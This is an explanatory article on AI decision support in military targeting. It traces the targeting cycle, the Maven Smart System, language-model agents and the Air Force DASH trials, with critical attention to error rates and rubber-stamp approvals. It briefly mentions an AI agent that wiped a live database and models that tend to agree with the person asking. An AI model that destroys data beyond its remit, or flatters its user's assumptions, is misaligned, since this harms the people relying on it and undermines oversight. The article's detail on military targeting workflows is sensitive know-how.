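# AI decision support in military command and control, and its integration into weapons with or without human approval

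## Command and control, the targeting cycle and the place of decision support

AI decision support in military command and control is the use of artificial intelligence to help commanders and their staffs understand a battlefield, make plans and choose what to attack. The software sorts sensor data, identifies possible targets, drafts plans and suggests which weapon to use. By design, it advises a person, who can accept or reject its suggestions. It can also send its output to a weapon, with or without a person's approval, and much of the controversy about these systems concerns this link to weapons.

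Command and control is a commander's exercise of authority over forces, together with the people, procedures and equipment needed to exercise it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) distinguishes command, the authority and responsibility to lead an organisation, from control, the authority to employ forces on a mission. Together, they cover the commander, a method for delegating authority to subordinates, a process for turning decisions into action, and the staff, facilities and communications that carry the orders.

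In this process, commanders repeatedly build an understanding of the situation, picture the result they want and a way to reach it, decide, and give direction. The U.S. Air Force treats this cycle as one version of the idea Colonel John Boyd described as "observe, orient, decide, act", and holds that the purpose of any such cycle is to decide at an advantageous speed. A commander who keeps making appropriate decisions faster than the opponent sets the pace of the fight, but making wrong decisions quickly does not give this advantage.

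The obstacle to speed is the volume of data. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) notes in a survey of military AI systems that satellites, drones and radars now collect more than human analysts can process without automated help. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study by Arthur Holland Michel for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of air defence, where a small crew cannot scan the whole sky by hand. The study also cites a test in which a planning tool cut the time needed to develop courses of action from 16 hours to 20 minutes. A course of action is a candidate plan that a commander can choose, change or reject. The time saved does not show whether the plans were any good.

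US defence officials want similar time savings across the whole force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), written for members of Congress, reports their argument that future conflicts may leave hours, minutes or even seconds for decisions that then took several days. They planned to connect the sensors of every service to one network, use algorithms to identify targets in the data, and recommend the best weapon for each. They compared this to Uber, which matches riders with drivers by distance and travel time. The comparison works for the matching but leaves out whether the target is lawful. Sceptics cited in the primer doubted that such a network could work securely under electronic attack, and asked how much of a role it would leave for humans.

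Commanders do not always need speed. The ICRC points to "tactical patience", a deliberate slowing of the tempo that military guidance recognises as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

### The targeting cycle

Targeting, one of several cycles within command and control, is the repeated process of setting aims, developing targets, carrying out attacks and assessing the results. Armed forces divide it differently. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), condenses the versions in several published manuals into four phases. In the example followed here through all four, a drone films a truck-mounted rocket launcher parked under trees at the edge of a farm.

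In the first phase of the cycle, before the drone takes off, a commander sets the aims, such as stopping rocket fire on a nearby town. These aims determine what the drone crews and analysts look for. AI has little part in this phase so far. Blanchard and Bruun consider using AI to set such aims more an aspiration than a practice, though they acknowledge that wargaming software may influence the aims indirectly.

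Target development comes next. Analysts notice the truck in the footage, check it against other intelligence and nominate it as a target. Target nomination means proposing a person, object or place as a target before anyone approves an attack. The staff also work out which weapon or unit is best placed to hit the launcher (weapon-target pairing) and estimate what the blast would do to the farmhouse. Armed forces reportedly already use AI in this phase to nominate targets and rank them by priority.

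In the third phase, mission execution, someone has to confirm that the launcher is still under the trees. A commander approves the attack and a crew fires. Software can help track the truck in the meantime, or show which weapons are available. If the truck drives off, or a family arrives at the farmhouse, the commander may have to suspend or cancel the attack.

Assessment is the last step in the cycle and often starts it again. The drone returns, and analysts judge whether the strike destroyed the launcher, missed it or hit a decoy. If the launcher survived, it goes back on the target list.

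Real operations seldom follow this order. Phases overlap, repeat and sometimes happen at the same time. The time available also varies. Staffs may spend weeks or months preparing an attack on a fixed installation, while a crew defending against an incoming missile has seconds. The launcher falls somewhere in between, because the truck may leave at any moment.

A military uses force against a target only during mission execution, but the decision to do so can begin in any of the first three phases. The commander's approval therefore comes late, after other people, using other software, have decided what to search for, which targets to list and which weapons to offer.

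### What a decision-support system does

A decision-support system is software that describes a situation, predicts how it will develop or recommends actions to a person, who decides what to do. A civilian example is a car navigation app, which shows traffic jams, estimates the arrival time and proposes a route that the driver can follow or ignore.

A military decision support system that describes a situation might label a vehicle in drone footage as an armoured fighting vehicle. One that makes predictions might estimate where a convoy is heading from its size, direction and speed. One that makes recommendations might propose long-range artillery as the best way to attack a tank. A single system can do one or all of these, and it need not use AI. Systems that do use AI rely on methods such as machine learning, in which a program derives rules from examples.

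The more a system does, the more assumptions its output contains. The ICRC contrasts a plain label, "armoured fighting vehicle", with an output that reports 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank, calls it a threat and advises an artillery strike. That advice depends on judgements about whose vehicle it is, what it might do and how best to respond, but the officer sees one line of text. If the underlying label is wrong, every later step builds on the mistake, and nobody may catch it when there is little time between steps.

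Even a system that gives no advice about attacking can affect who or what is attacked. Blanchard and Bruun note that a tool that ranks possible targets influences which of them its user looks at. For example, the user may miss a launcher that is clearly visible in the footage because the software ranked it ninetieth.

### From written rules to language models

Computers were helping soldiers make decisions before the term "decision support system" appeared in a management journal in 1971. Power's *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems* identifies SAGE, the North American air-defence network that the United States completed in 1962, as probably the first such system built around large stores of data. Michael Scott Morton, one of the two scholars who introduced the term, had earlier tested the idea with managers planning the production of laundry equipment.

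Military decision-support programs of the 1970s and 1980s used hand-written rules. *KNOBS* (Engelman, Berg and Bischoff, 1979) describes an experimental program at the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation, as a "tactical mission planning consultant". A fuller record survives of a prototype that the RAND Corporation built for the Pentagon's research agency. *TATR* (Callero, Waterman and Kipps, 1984) describes how this program handled target nomination and weapon-target pairing by ranking enemy airfields, choosing what to hit on each and identifying suitable aircraft and munitions.

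TATR's rules came from interviews with experienced Air Force targeting officers and were written in a programming language close enough to English for those officers to read. One rule rated parked aircraft as targets. If more than 25% of the aircraft at an airfield stood in the open, they were an "excellent" target; above 20% they were "very good", above 15% "good", and otherwise the program did not recommend them. TATR then estimated how far an attack would reduce the number of flights each airfield could launch in a day, and ranked the airfields by that estimate. It produced nothing unless a user asked, and the user could overrule the list, change the weapons or rewrite the rules.

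Callero and colleagues wanted such an aid for two reasons. Planners worked under time pressure, and at the outbreak of a war many of them would be officers with little experience of targeting, so a program that stored the knowledge of the few experts would help. Unless someone entered a damage report, the prototype assumed that every planned strike had taken place and achieved the predicted damage, and it planned the following day on that basis. This default deserves attention in any later system because, without damage reports, the assessment phase of the cycle consisted of the program's own forecast.

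Rules of this kind always give the same output for the same input, and a person can look up why. But they work poorly for problems that nobody can write down in full, such as how to recognise a launcher under trees in poor light. With machine learning, developers instead show the program many labelled images, and it learns to classify a new object by how closely it resembles the objects in each category. Wood and colleagues describe this shift from writing rules to training on data, and say that such models can now process imagery, radar, intercepted calls and social-media posts. But the ICRC warns that people find it harder to tell why a learned model gave a particular answer, and that such models can fail in ways that testing never revealed.

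Language models, which learn to generate text by training on very large amounts of it, have since enabled decision support systems to draft briefings and answer questions in ordinary English. Rosen and Anderson-Samways report in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on the military risks, that some current systems rely partly on the most capable commercial models. Anthropic's Claude, for example, is reportedly part of the Maven Smart System, a US military platform from the software company Palantir.

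Their memo sketches how an officer might use such a system. The system uses AI agents, which are built on a language model and can carry out several steps, using software tools, without a prompt for each one. The agents combine intercepted messages, satellite images and posts by local civilians into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian damage. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. When news arrives that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only weapons already in the area. The system suggests a munition with a larger blast radius and revises the damage estimate. The commander and a military lawyer then weigh the added danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

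The scenario is hypothetical, but comparing it with TATR shows how much has changed. A TATR user who doubted a rating could open the file and find the 25% rule. The officer in this scenario can check sources and confidence levels, but there may be no written rule to find.

### People, loops and the law

Armed forces and their critics describe the human role by where it sits relative to a "loop", the path from detecting a target to attacking it. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervisor stops it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts once activated, and no person can intervene in time.

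For the launcher at the farm, an officer in the loop would have to approve a proposed artillery strike before it went ahead. An officer on the loop would have perhaps twenty seconds to cancel it. With no officer in or on the loop, the system would attack whatever matched its description of a launcher. The officer's role can change without any change of equipment. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile, which has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently.

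Whoever or whatever starts the attack, the law of war applies to it. Three of its rules matter most for targeting:

- Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
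- Precautions in attack require those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to avoid civilian harm, or at least to minimise it.

At the farm, this means asking whether the tubes on the truck are launch tubes or irrigation pipes, whether anyone is asleep in the house, and whether waiting an hour would give them time to leave or mean losing the launcher. The ICRC accepts that software can inform the answers but insists that people must make the legal judgements and remain responsible for them.

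It is harder to say when a person has made such a judgement. Holland Michel, in a study for the ICRC, argues that a decision is a human act, so someone who does exactly what the software proposes has still decided. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue, in effect, that this gives too much weight to the final approval, because the system has already structured the choice by then. Blanchard and Bruun go further, arguing that in the worst case, where operators passively approve whatever appears on the screen, an advisory tool has become a "de facto" autonomous weapon. The formal arrangement is the same whether an officer studies the footage of the truck for ten minutes or approves the strike in four seconds. This leaves open whether the person still decides once the recommendation can control the weapon.

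## How a system turns sensor data into a recommended strike

The US armed forces use the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform, for targeting. More is public about it than about most software of its kind, but its budget and much of its design are secret. Outsiders know about it mainly from official demonstrations, the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, and unpublished Palantir documents that researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, have read. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* draws on all three and distinguishes the system from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and, among other things, trains models to recognise objects in images. The Maven Smart System is the platform on the user's screen, which combines the output of those models with many other feeds.

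The programme began because cameras were producing more images than analysts could review. An executive at the commercial satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. With Maven, software goes through the images first, and people look mostly at what it has marked.

### From feeds to a labelled object

The system first collects the feeds. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, including drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents, often in formats that only one device uses. Ordinary software handles most of this step, converting the formats and placing each report on one map. People used to do this by hand, sometimes from printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven in its early years, said analysts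 spent 97% of their time gathering the data and 3% analysing it. People still decide where the drones fly and which feeds may enter the system.

The typical error at this stage is stale data. If a drone filmed the launcher at the farm twenty minutes ago and the truck then drove off at 40 kilometres an hour, the marker on the map could be 13 kilometres out. Outdated records about buildings are harder to notice, because nobody expects a building to move. A barracks may have become a clinic since someone last updated its file. According to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried in June 2026, some targeting experts hope that software will compare target records with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to check. That would help only where the public map is newer than the military record.

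The next step is detection, which relies mainly on machine learning. For each object it finds, a model called a detector typically produces an outline, a label such as "launcher" and a score. Ordinary software hides results below a chosen score and shows the rest, in Maven's case as yellow boxes on the screen. Raising this threshold reduces the number of false boxes but also hides more real launchers. Someone has to choose the threshold, and the analyst watching the screen may not know what it is.

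The first detectors, which the Maven team sent to US special operators in Somalia in 2017, worked badly. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Manson, this was because the software judged each frame of video separately, so a box would flicker on and off over the same object. The software also marked everything in view, and the analysts soon stopped using it. They tried again after the team sent someone who understood their work, and together they settled details such as whether to mark a person with an open box or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book by Kraus (2026), reports that even then more than half of the detections were wrong.

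A detector can be right about almost every object and still draw mostly false boxes. Suppose a region holds 10,000 vehicles, ten of which are launchers. A detector that finds nine of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles produces nine true boxes and about a hundred false ones. About one box in twelve contains a launcher, and that proportion falls as launchers get rarer.

Detectors also fail when a scene differs from their training images. When US officers in Europe began using Maven to help Ukraine in 2022, its models performed poorly on snow and tanks. In the podcast conversation *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) recount how the team gathered more satellite images and pressed companies such as Microsoft and Amazon to improve the algorithms overnight. In figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Nordot summarized, soldiers correctly identified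 a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, or 30% in snow. CSIS reports that the platform has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no newer error rate.

A person then confirms or rejects each label, sometimes very quickly. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm as "Accept. Accept. Accept."

The third step, fusion, combines reports into a track, a running record of one object's identity and movements. A drone image of a truck, a radar return from the same field and an intercepted radio call may all come from one launcher, or from a launcher, a tractor and a passing car. Fusion software compares times, positions, speeds and types to estimate which reports belong together, using fixed formulas or a learned model. CSIS describes Maven as fusing all its sources on one map, but does not explain how far matching reports to the same object is left to the software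 rather than the analyst.

Errors in combining sensor data can attach a launcher's identity to a tractor or turn one truck into two. They can also make weak evidence look strong. If one report comes straight from a drone and another from an intelligence summary of the same video, the track appears to have two independent sources. Under the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026, as quoted by NDTV, AI is expected to corroborate data by comparing it across several platforms. This comparison adds confidence only if the sources are independent.

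### From object to order

In the fourth step, someone nominates a track as a target. The software's part is mostly clerical. It creates a record with the location, images and label, and adds it to a list. Deciding whether to nominate a track is a harder judgement than the one a detector makes. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform, describes a separate stage of filtering potential targets down to the lawful, valid ones.

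OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an early test of the whole sequence, which soldiers of the corps ran at their base in North Carolina in 2020. A program scanned satellite images, picked out a tank and prompted the soldiers to confirm it. When they did, the system sent a message to a HIMARS, a truck that fires guided rockets. The tank was decommissioned and used as a practice target. In a war, the label "tank" would have been just as correct, but the rocket would have destroyed scrap.

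Prioritising, the fifth step, puts the list in order. Commanders set the priorities, software sorts the entries, and operators can rearrange them. TATR, the RAND prototype of the 1980s, sorted by written rules that any user could read. Public accounts of Maven give no such rules, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the ranking comes from a fixed formula and how much from a learned model. With either method, a mislabelled entry will be ranked incorrectly.

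For the sixth step, weapon-target pairing, Maven has an algorithm that proposes and ranks aircraft or other units for a strike. In public demonstrations, the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Most of this is arithmetic on a database and needs no machine learning. The ranking goes wrong if the database is wrong, for instance if it lists a jet as available after the jet has dropped its bombs. It can also go wrong with accurate data if the algorithm leaves out a relevant factor. An aircraft that ranks first on time, distance and fuel may carry a bomb too large for a target next to a farmhouse. Maven can show the locations of civilians and friendly forces on the same screen, but the user still has to weigh them against the ranking.

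Ordinary workflow software then sends the request up the chain of command for approval and records who approved what. A person makes the decision, and the main danger is misplaced confidence. By this point the launcher has a label, a track, a priority and a proposed weapon, all of which look equally certain. The commander will learn of any doubts the analyst had when confirming the label only if someone wrote them down.

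The eighth step is to send the order as a digital message. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says that before Maven, staff worked across eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. Copying coordinates this way can cause typing errors, which a direct link removes, but it also gave several people a reason to look at the target again. The 2020 test took 743 minutes from start to finish, which left plenty of time to reconsider the strike.

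In the last step, damage assessment, the user watches the strike through the same drones and satellites and stores the result in the platform. An analyst told CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* that algorithms now assess damage as well as build target files. But an image of a burning vehicle does not establish what the vehicle was. If the detector mistook a truck full of irrigation pipes for a launcher, it may well classify the wreck as a destroyed launcher, and the assessment would confirm the original mistake.

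### What language models and agents added

Language models came later than image detectors. In Bateman and Manson's account of the 2026 war with Iran, image detectors still find the targets, and language models speed up the steps between finding a target and deciding what to do about it.

In Maven, users reach these models through a layer of Palantir software. One tool answers questions about documents the user uploads. Another provides assistants loaded with a unit's own information, a third lets staff without programming skills build their own small functions, and a fourth helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies. In Palantir's 2023 demonstration of capabilities that were still being planned, an analyst asked about enemy activity in plain language, received several courses of action and put parts of one into effect from the same screen. Sean Batir, a former chief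 technology officer of Maven, told Manson that the models can also take in thousands of detections and look for patterns over time. Anthropic's Claude did this work until the company's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. Palantir has since named models from OpenAI and xAI among the replacements.

An unnamed official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image detection. If the two gains multiply, targeting is fifty times faster overall. The official gave no figure for errors.

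Errors from language models are harder to spot than errors from detectors. A detector may draw a box around the wrong thing or miss the right one. This tends to happen in conditions that people can name, such as snow, and engineers can measure the error rate by testing the detector on images whose contents they know. An analyst who doubts a box can look at the picture inside it. Language models make their errors in fluent sentences. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a paper on how officer cadets respond to machine advice, notes that current AI errors often take the form of plausible but false output. A summary can turn a detection with a score of 60% into "a launcher at the farm" and leave out both the score and the picture. Manson adds that models tend to agree with the person asking. An officer who asks which of four trucks is preparing to fire may be given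 one of the four, even if the evidence suggests that none of them is.

The two kinds of error can also combine. In a setup Palantir described in March 2026, Maven takes in detections from drone sensors and an AI agent turns them into recommendations for next steps, so a false detection carries over into the recommendations. A common safeguard is to have the model check its answer before showing it. This may catch a contradiction in the text, but not a false detection, unless the model also has access to the image.

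The Pentagon has since moved from models that answer questions to agents that run continuously. On 25 June 2026 it announced Agent Network, one of seven priority projects in its AI strategy. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary of the strategy, gives the project's scope as battle management and decision support "from campaign planning through execution". (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that constantly scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. Palantir supplies part of the technology, and Lumbra, a smaller company, supplies software to coordinate the agents. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent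 Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the first uses will be military decision-making and "predictive targeting", with people in supervisory roles.

The Pentagon says that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets. That is accurate if selecting means making the final choice. But an agent that scans the feeds unprompted, instead of waiting for an analyst to query it, also determines which events reach the commander. If it offers three options that each name a target, it has done much of the work analysts used to do when they nominated targets. The announcement promises rigorous testing but reports no results.

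Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) sets out two objections, one of them from Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token (a word or piece of a word). Sikka argues that when a task needs more calculation than this allows, the model will make things up. The limit is real, but agents can get round much of it by working through more tokens or passing the calculation to another program. His argument is therefore a reason to test agents on hard tasks, but it does not show that they must fail.

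The other, more serious objection is about supervision. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about AI agents, has seen them do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but also points to a company whose agent wiped a live database. Pashkov warns that agents cannot detect when they are going wrong unless people set them up carefully. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme was enthusiastic about letting staff build their own agents, but said that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. Someone testing an image detector at least knows which model to test, but may have no complete list of the agents in a network where many units add their own.

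### From pilot project to standing programme

Project Maven began when a colleague of Cukor's paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. According to Kraus, this impressed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, who formally approved the project in April 2017. The team had six members at first, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that year. Work wanted AI in the field by December, so the team rushed to hold a trial in Somalia. Manson told Hendrix that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people.

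Google supplied some of Maven's early algorithms, and Cukor hoped that it would also build a "Google Earth for war". In 2018 Google employees protested against the work, and the company decided not to renew its contract. But its algorithms stayed in use until the contract ended in 2019, and another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020. Meanwhile Cukor had turned to Palantir, which competed with other companies to build a prototype and largely won. This prototype became the Maven Smart System.

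The platform had its first large operational test in the war in Ukraine. From the spring of 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps used it to find Russian equipment and passed the locations to Ukrainian forces as "points of interest" rather than "targets". The corps passed on 70 locations on some days and 267 on its busiest day. The platform then spread through the US armed forces. In 2025 the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract rose above $1 billion, and NATO bought its own version for the command that runs its military operations.

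On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered that the Maven Smart System become a programme of record, a formally approved purchase with a place in the Pentagon's budget. Part of Project Maven already had that status at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images. Feinberg's memo also moved oversight to the Pentagon's digital and AI office. CSIS reads the change as a long-term commitment to Palantir's product. For the 2027 financial year the Pentagon has asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

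Nobody outside the Pentagon seems to know how many people use it. CSIS estimates about 80,000, based on a reported 20,000 users in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Press reports in March 2026 put the number of users among US personnel at close to 25,000.

Maven's uses have widened. In September 2026 Stanley said that the Pentagon was finding uses for it in logistics, troop readiness and budgeting, and that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (ExecutiveGov, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands, including the reserves. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that about 5,500 Marines had used it in one month that summer, and that it processes about six million pages of text a day across the armed forces. A supply officer checking ammunition stocks and an analyst looking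 for launchers may now work from the same data, so an error in a shared record can affect both.

### Twenty people and two thousand

Supporters of Maven often compare the 18th Airborne Corps's work on the platform with the work of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Probasco, many regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history, and the corps used Maven to match the cell's performance with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

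The comparison measures efficiency, meaning how much targeting a given number of people can do. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps when the work began, judged the developers on that. Kahn and colleagues cite Probasco's study for the further claim that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Neither figure comes with a rate of false or missed targets. A cell that processed the same number of targets with twice as many mistakes would score the same on efficiency.

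The conditions also differed, since the Iraq cell worked in a war against an enemy who moved and hid, while the corps achieved its result in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Probasco's evidence comes from interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, most of whom had helped to build or run the system, and from watching one development exercise in June 2023. This is good evidence of how the corps built the platform, which was the purpose of the study, but the study did not audit the platform's results.

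The two staff numbers may also cover different kinds of staff. Probasco saw company engineers working beside soldiers during an exercise, teaching them to use the system and collecting complaints. At least 21 companies contributed software, and other people had labelled the images used to train the detectors. If the 20 includes only the soldiers in the cell, while the 2,000 includes everyone who supported the cell in Iraq, the real reduction in staff is less than a hundredfold, though probably still large.

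Probasco reports that accuracy varied. When soldiers noticed that one algorithm got worse as the weather changed, they worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also sometimes switched algorithms off when their accuracy dropped. To do that, they needed enough time with each result to see that something was wrong. The Army's leaders hope that units using Maven will eventually make a thousand good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared those decisions equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per target.

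## What armed forces are trying on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyber operations

An average such as 72 seconds per target doesn't show how much the available time varies. A ship's crew that first detects a subsonic missile at the horizon, about 25 kilometres away, has roughly a minute and a half to stop it. An artillery battery in Ukraine has seven or eight minutes to fire and move before the enemy fires back. Staff planning an air strike may have days. These groups differ just as much in what they can see, so a tool that works well in one setting may be dangerous in another.

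### Linking any sensor to any weapon

The Pentagon's plan for a single network across the services, which its officials compared to Uber, covers land, sea, air, space and cyber operations. Under the plan, called joint all-domain command and control, a satellite could find a target for a howitzer, or an Army radar could guide a Navy missile. The Pentagon puts "combined" in front of the name because it wants allies on the network too.

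Such a network makes automated weapon-target pairing attractive because the number of possible pairs grows quickly. An officer with one target and three artillery batteries has three pairs to compare. With 50 targets and 200 weapons, there are 10,000, and few of those weapons work alone. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Captain Steven Mohan, an air battle manager (an officer who directs aircraft during a fight), describes a single task that requires weapons on two different aircraft, an intelligence aircraft to support them and a data link.

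People also know their own service's equipment best. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, another battle manager, told DefenseScoop that he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft when a satellite might do the job without risking a crew. He added that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. This is a good reason to want software that suggests those systems, but it also makes the software harder to supervise, because someone who would never have thought of a satellite or a destroyer will struggle to notice when the software recommends the wrong one.

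A data link to a system also does not give anyone the authority to use it. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team developing these tools, points out in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* that an air battle manager cannot order a space or cyber operation. The battle manager prepares the options, and a commander with the right authority chooses among them.

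### In the air: the DASH trials

The US Air Force has run the most informative public trials of AI-generated plans. In each Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software teams get about two weeks in Las Vegas to build a tool for one battle management decision, working beside its future users. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 such decisions.

The first trial, in April 2025, dealt with what could be done about an object on the battlefield, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it. Four companies and one Air Force team took part. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario unaided, then a similar one with the new tools. Because the aided run came second, practice may explain some of the sevenfold increase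 in speed, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

In DASH 2, held in July 2025, six companies and an Air Force team built tools that ranked the available weapons for each target, and tested them in 45-minute simulations. DASH 3, held that September, covered full courses of action. Seven teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators on problems such as planning a strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship.

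Official accounts of the results differ, especially for DASH 2. The figures below come from the Air Force, from the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, from Ohlund, and from Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the same team.

| Trial | Source of the figures | Time with AI | Number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
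| DASH 1 | Air Force | One-seventh of the unaided time | Three times as many valid ones | Error rate on par with people |
| DASH 2 | Department of War | Under 10 seconds | 30 times as many | Accuracy on par with people |
| DASH 2 | Ohlund | One-sixteenth of the unaided time | 30 times as many | Error rate similar to people's; about 70% valid for one company |
| DASH 2 | General Claude | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes | 10, against 3 | Some plans not workable |
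| DASH 3 | Air Force | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | No figure | 97% workable for the best tool, 48% for people |

General Claude's times imply that the software produced a set of plans 120 times faster than people did. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives a figure of 400 because it also counts how many plans each side produced. Ohlund's figure for the same trial is 16. Perhaps the general timed only the software, while Ohlund's team included the time people spent reading and choosing, but neither has explained the difference. The time it takes to reach a decision matters more to a commander than how quickly the software lists plans.

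The accounts of quality are easier to reconcile, because software can make about as many errors as people and still produce plans that would fail. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports the general's example of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. This mistake is harder to catch than an absurd one because the plan looks sensible to anyone who does not check the weather.

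The volume of output makes checking harder still. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, about 90 of the solutions to each problem would be invalid. A battle manager who divided the hour equally among the problems would have three minutes to check each set of 300. In practice people will look at only the top few, so the quality of the ranking matters far more than the number of solutions.

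The DASH 3 result is the most impressive, but it needs the most careful reading because it compares the best of several tools (the 97%) with typical human performance (the 48%). Neither Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives a figure for the average tool, a figure for the best human team, or the criteria for a workable plan.

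Ohlund gave Breaking Defense further caveats. The organisers had deliberately put people under stress, giving them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training that involved ships, satellites and jamming. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which the human planners often forgot under pressure. The company with the winning tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated all the text into a form its software could use. Human planners might also have done better with well-organised data.

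Another reason for caution is that some of the rise in quality between DASH 2 and DASH 3 may have come from an easier test. The DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, which was behind the general's example of a bad plan in DASH 2. Organisers added some of its effects, such as closed airfields, by hand. The rise may also reflect differences in the tasks and the extra time developers had had to learn.

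Even so, the result shows a real advantage. Software that has every missile's range and every jammer's success rate in a clean table can still use them after 50 minutes, when a person under stress may have forgotten some. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

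The other steps matter because errors accumulate. If each of 13 steps were right 97% of the time and nobody caught the mistakes, only about 67% of plans would have no errors. In May 2026 the Air Force began linking steps together in a trial called MASH. One tool recommended what could be done about a target, another matched weapons to it, and a third added the supporting aircraft and timing. Captain Adam Sochia said his team could complete five or six tasks in the time that one had taken a week earlier. The Air Force has published no error rate for the combined tools.

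### On land: from a sighting to a gun crew

Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025) describes the US Army's existing procedure for artillery strikes. When a drone finds, say, a rocket launcher at a farm, an intelligence platform passes the sighting to a strike cell at division headquarters, where staff vet it by hand and nominate the target. A second cell, which also manages the airspace, decides whether to use artillery, aircraft or something else, such as jamming. If it chooses artillery, a third cell picks a well-placed battery with enough shells. That battery's fire direction cell receives the data and directs the howitzer crew.

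Each handover takes time, and the launcher may leave in the meantime. The Army's Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, moves the separate systems for intelligence, supply and artillery onto shared data and runs applications on top of it. One application, the Artillery Execution Suite, carries targets along the chain of handovers and does some of the analysis.

Soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division first fired a howitzer using the new artillery software in September 2025. In a rehearsal a few days earlier, the old system had needed more than two hours of troubleshooting because of a problem with how it counts days. The new one was ready before the crew had finished digging the gun in. The comparison showed the benefit of software that starts up properly, but it did not test how the software matches weapons to targets, because there was no choice of which unit would fire.

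By February 2026 the division could fire from six networked artillery systems, up from one, according to Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026). In May it ran an exercise with two brigades while a friendly "red team" attacked its networks. Commanders used AI to help recognise targets, predict supply needs and plan missions. Every forward observer, the soldier who spots targets for the guns, carried a device connected to the division's main system. A fire support officer still sent each mission to the guns, according to Bailey and Walker's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (2026).

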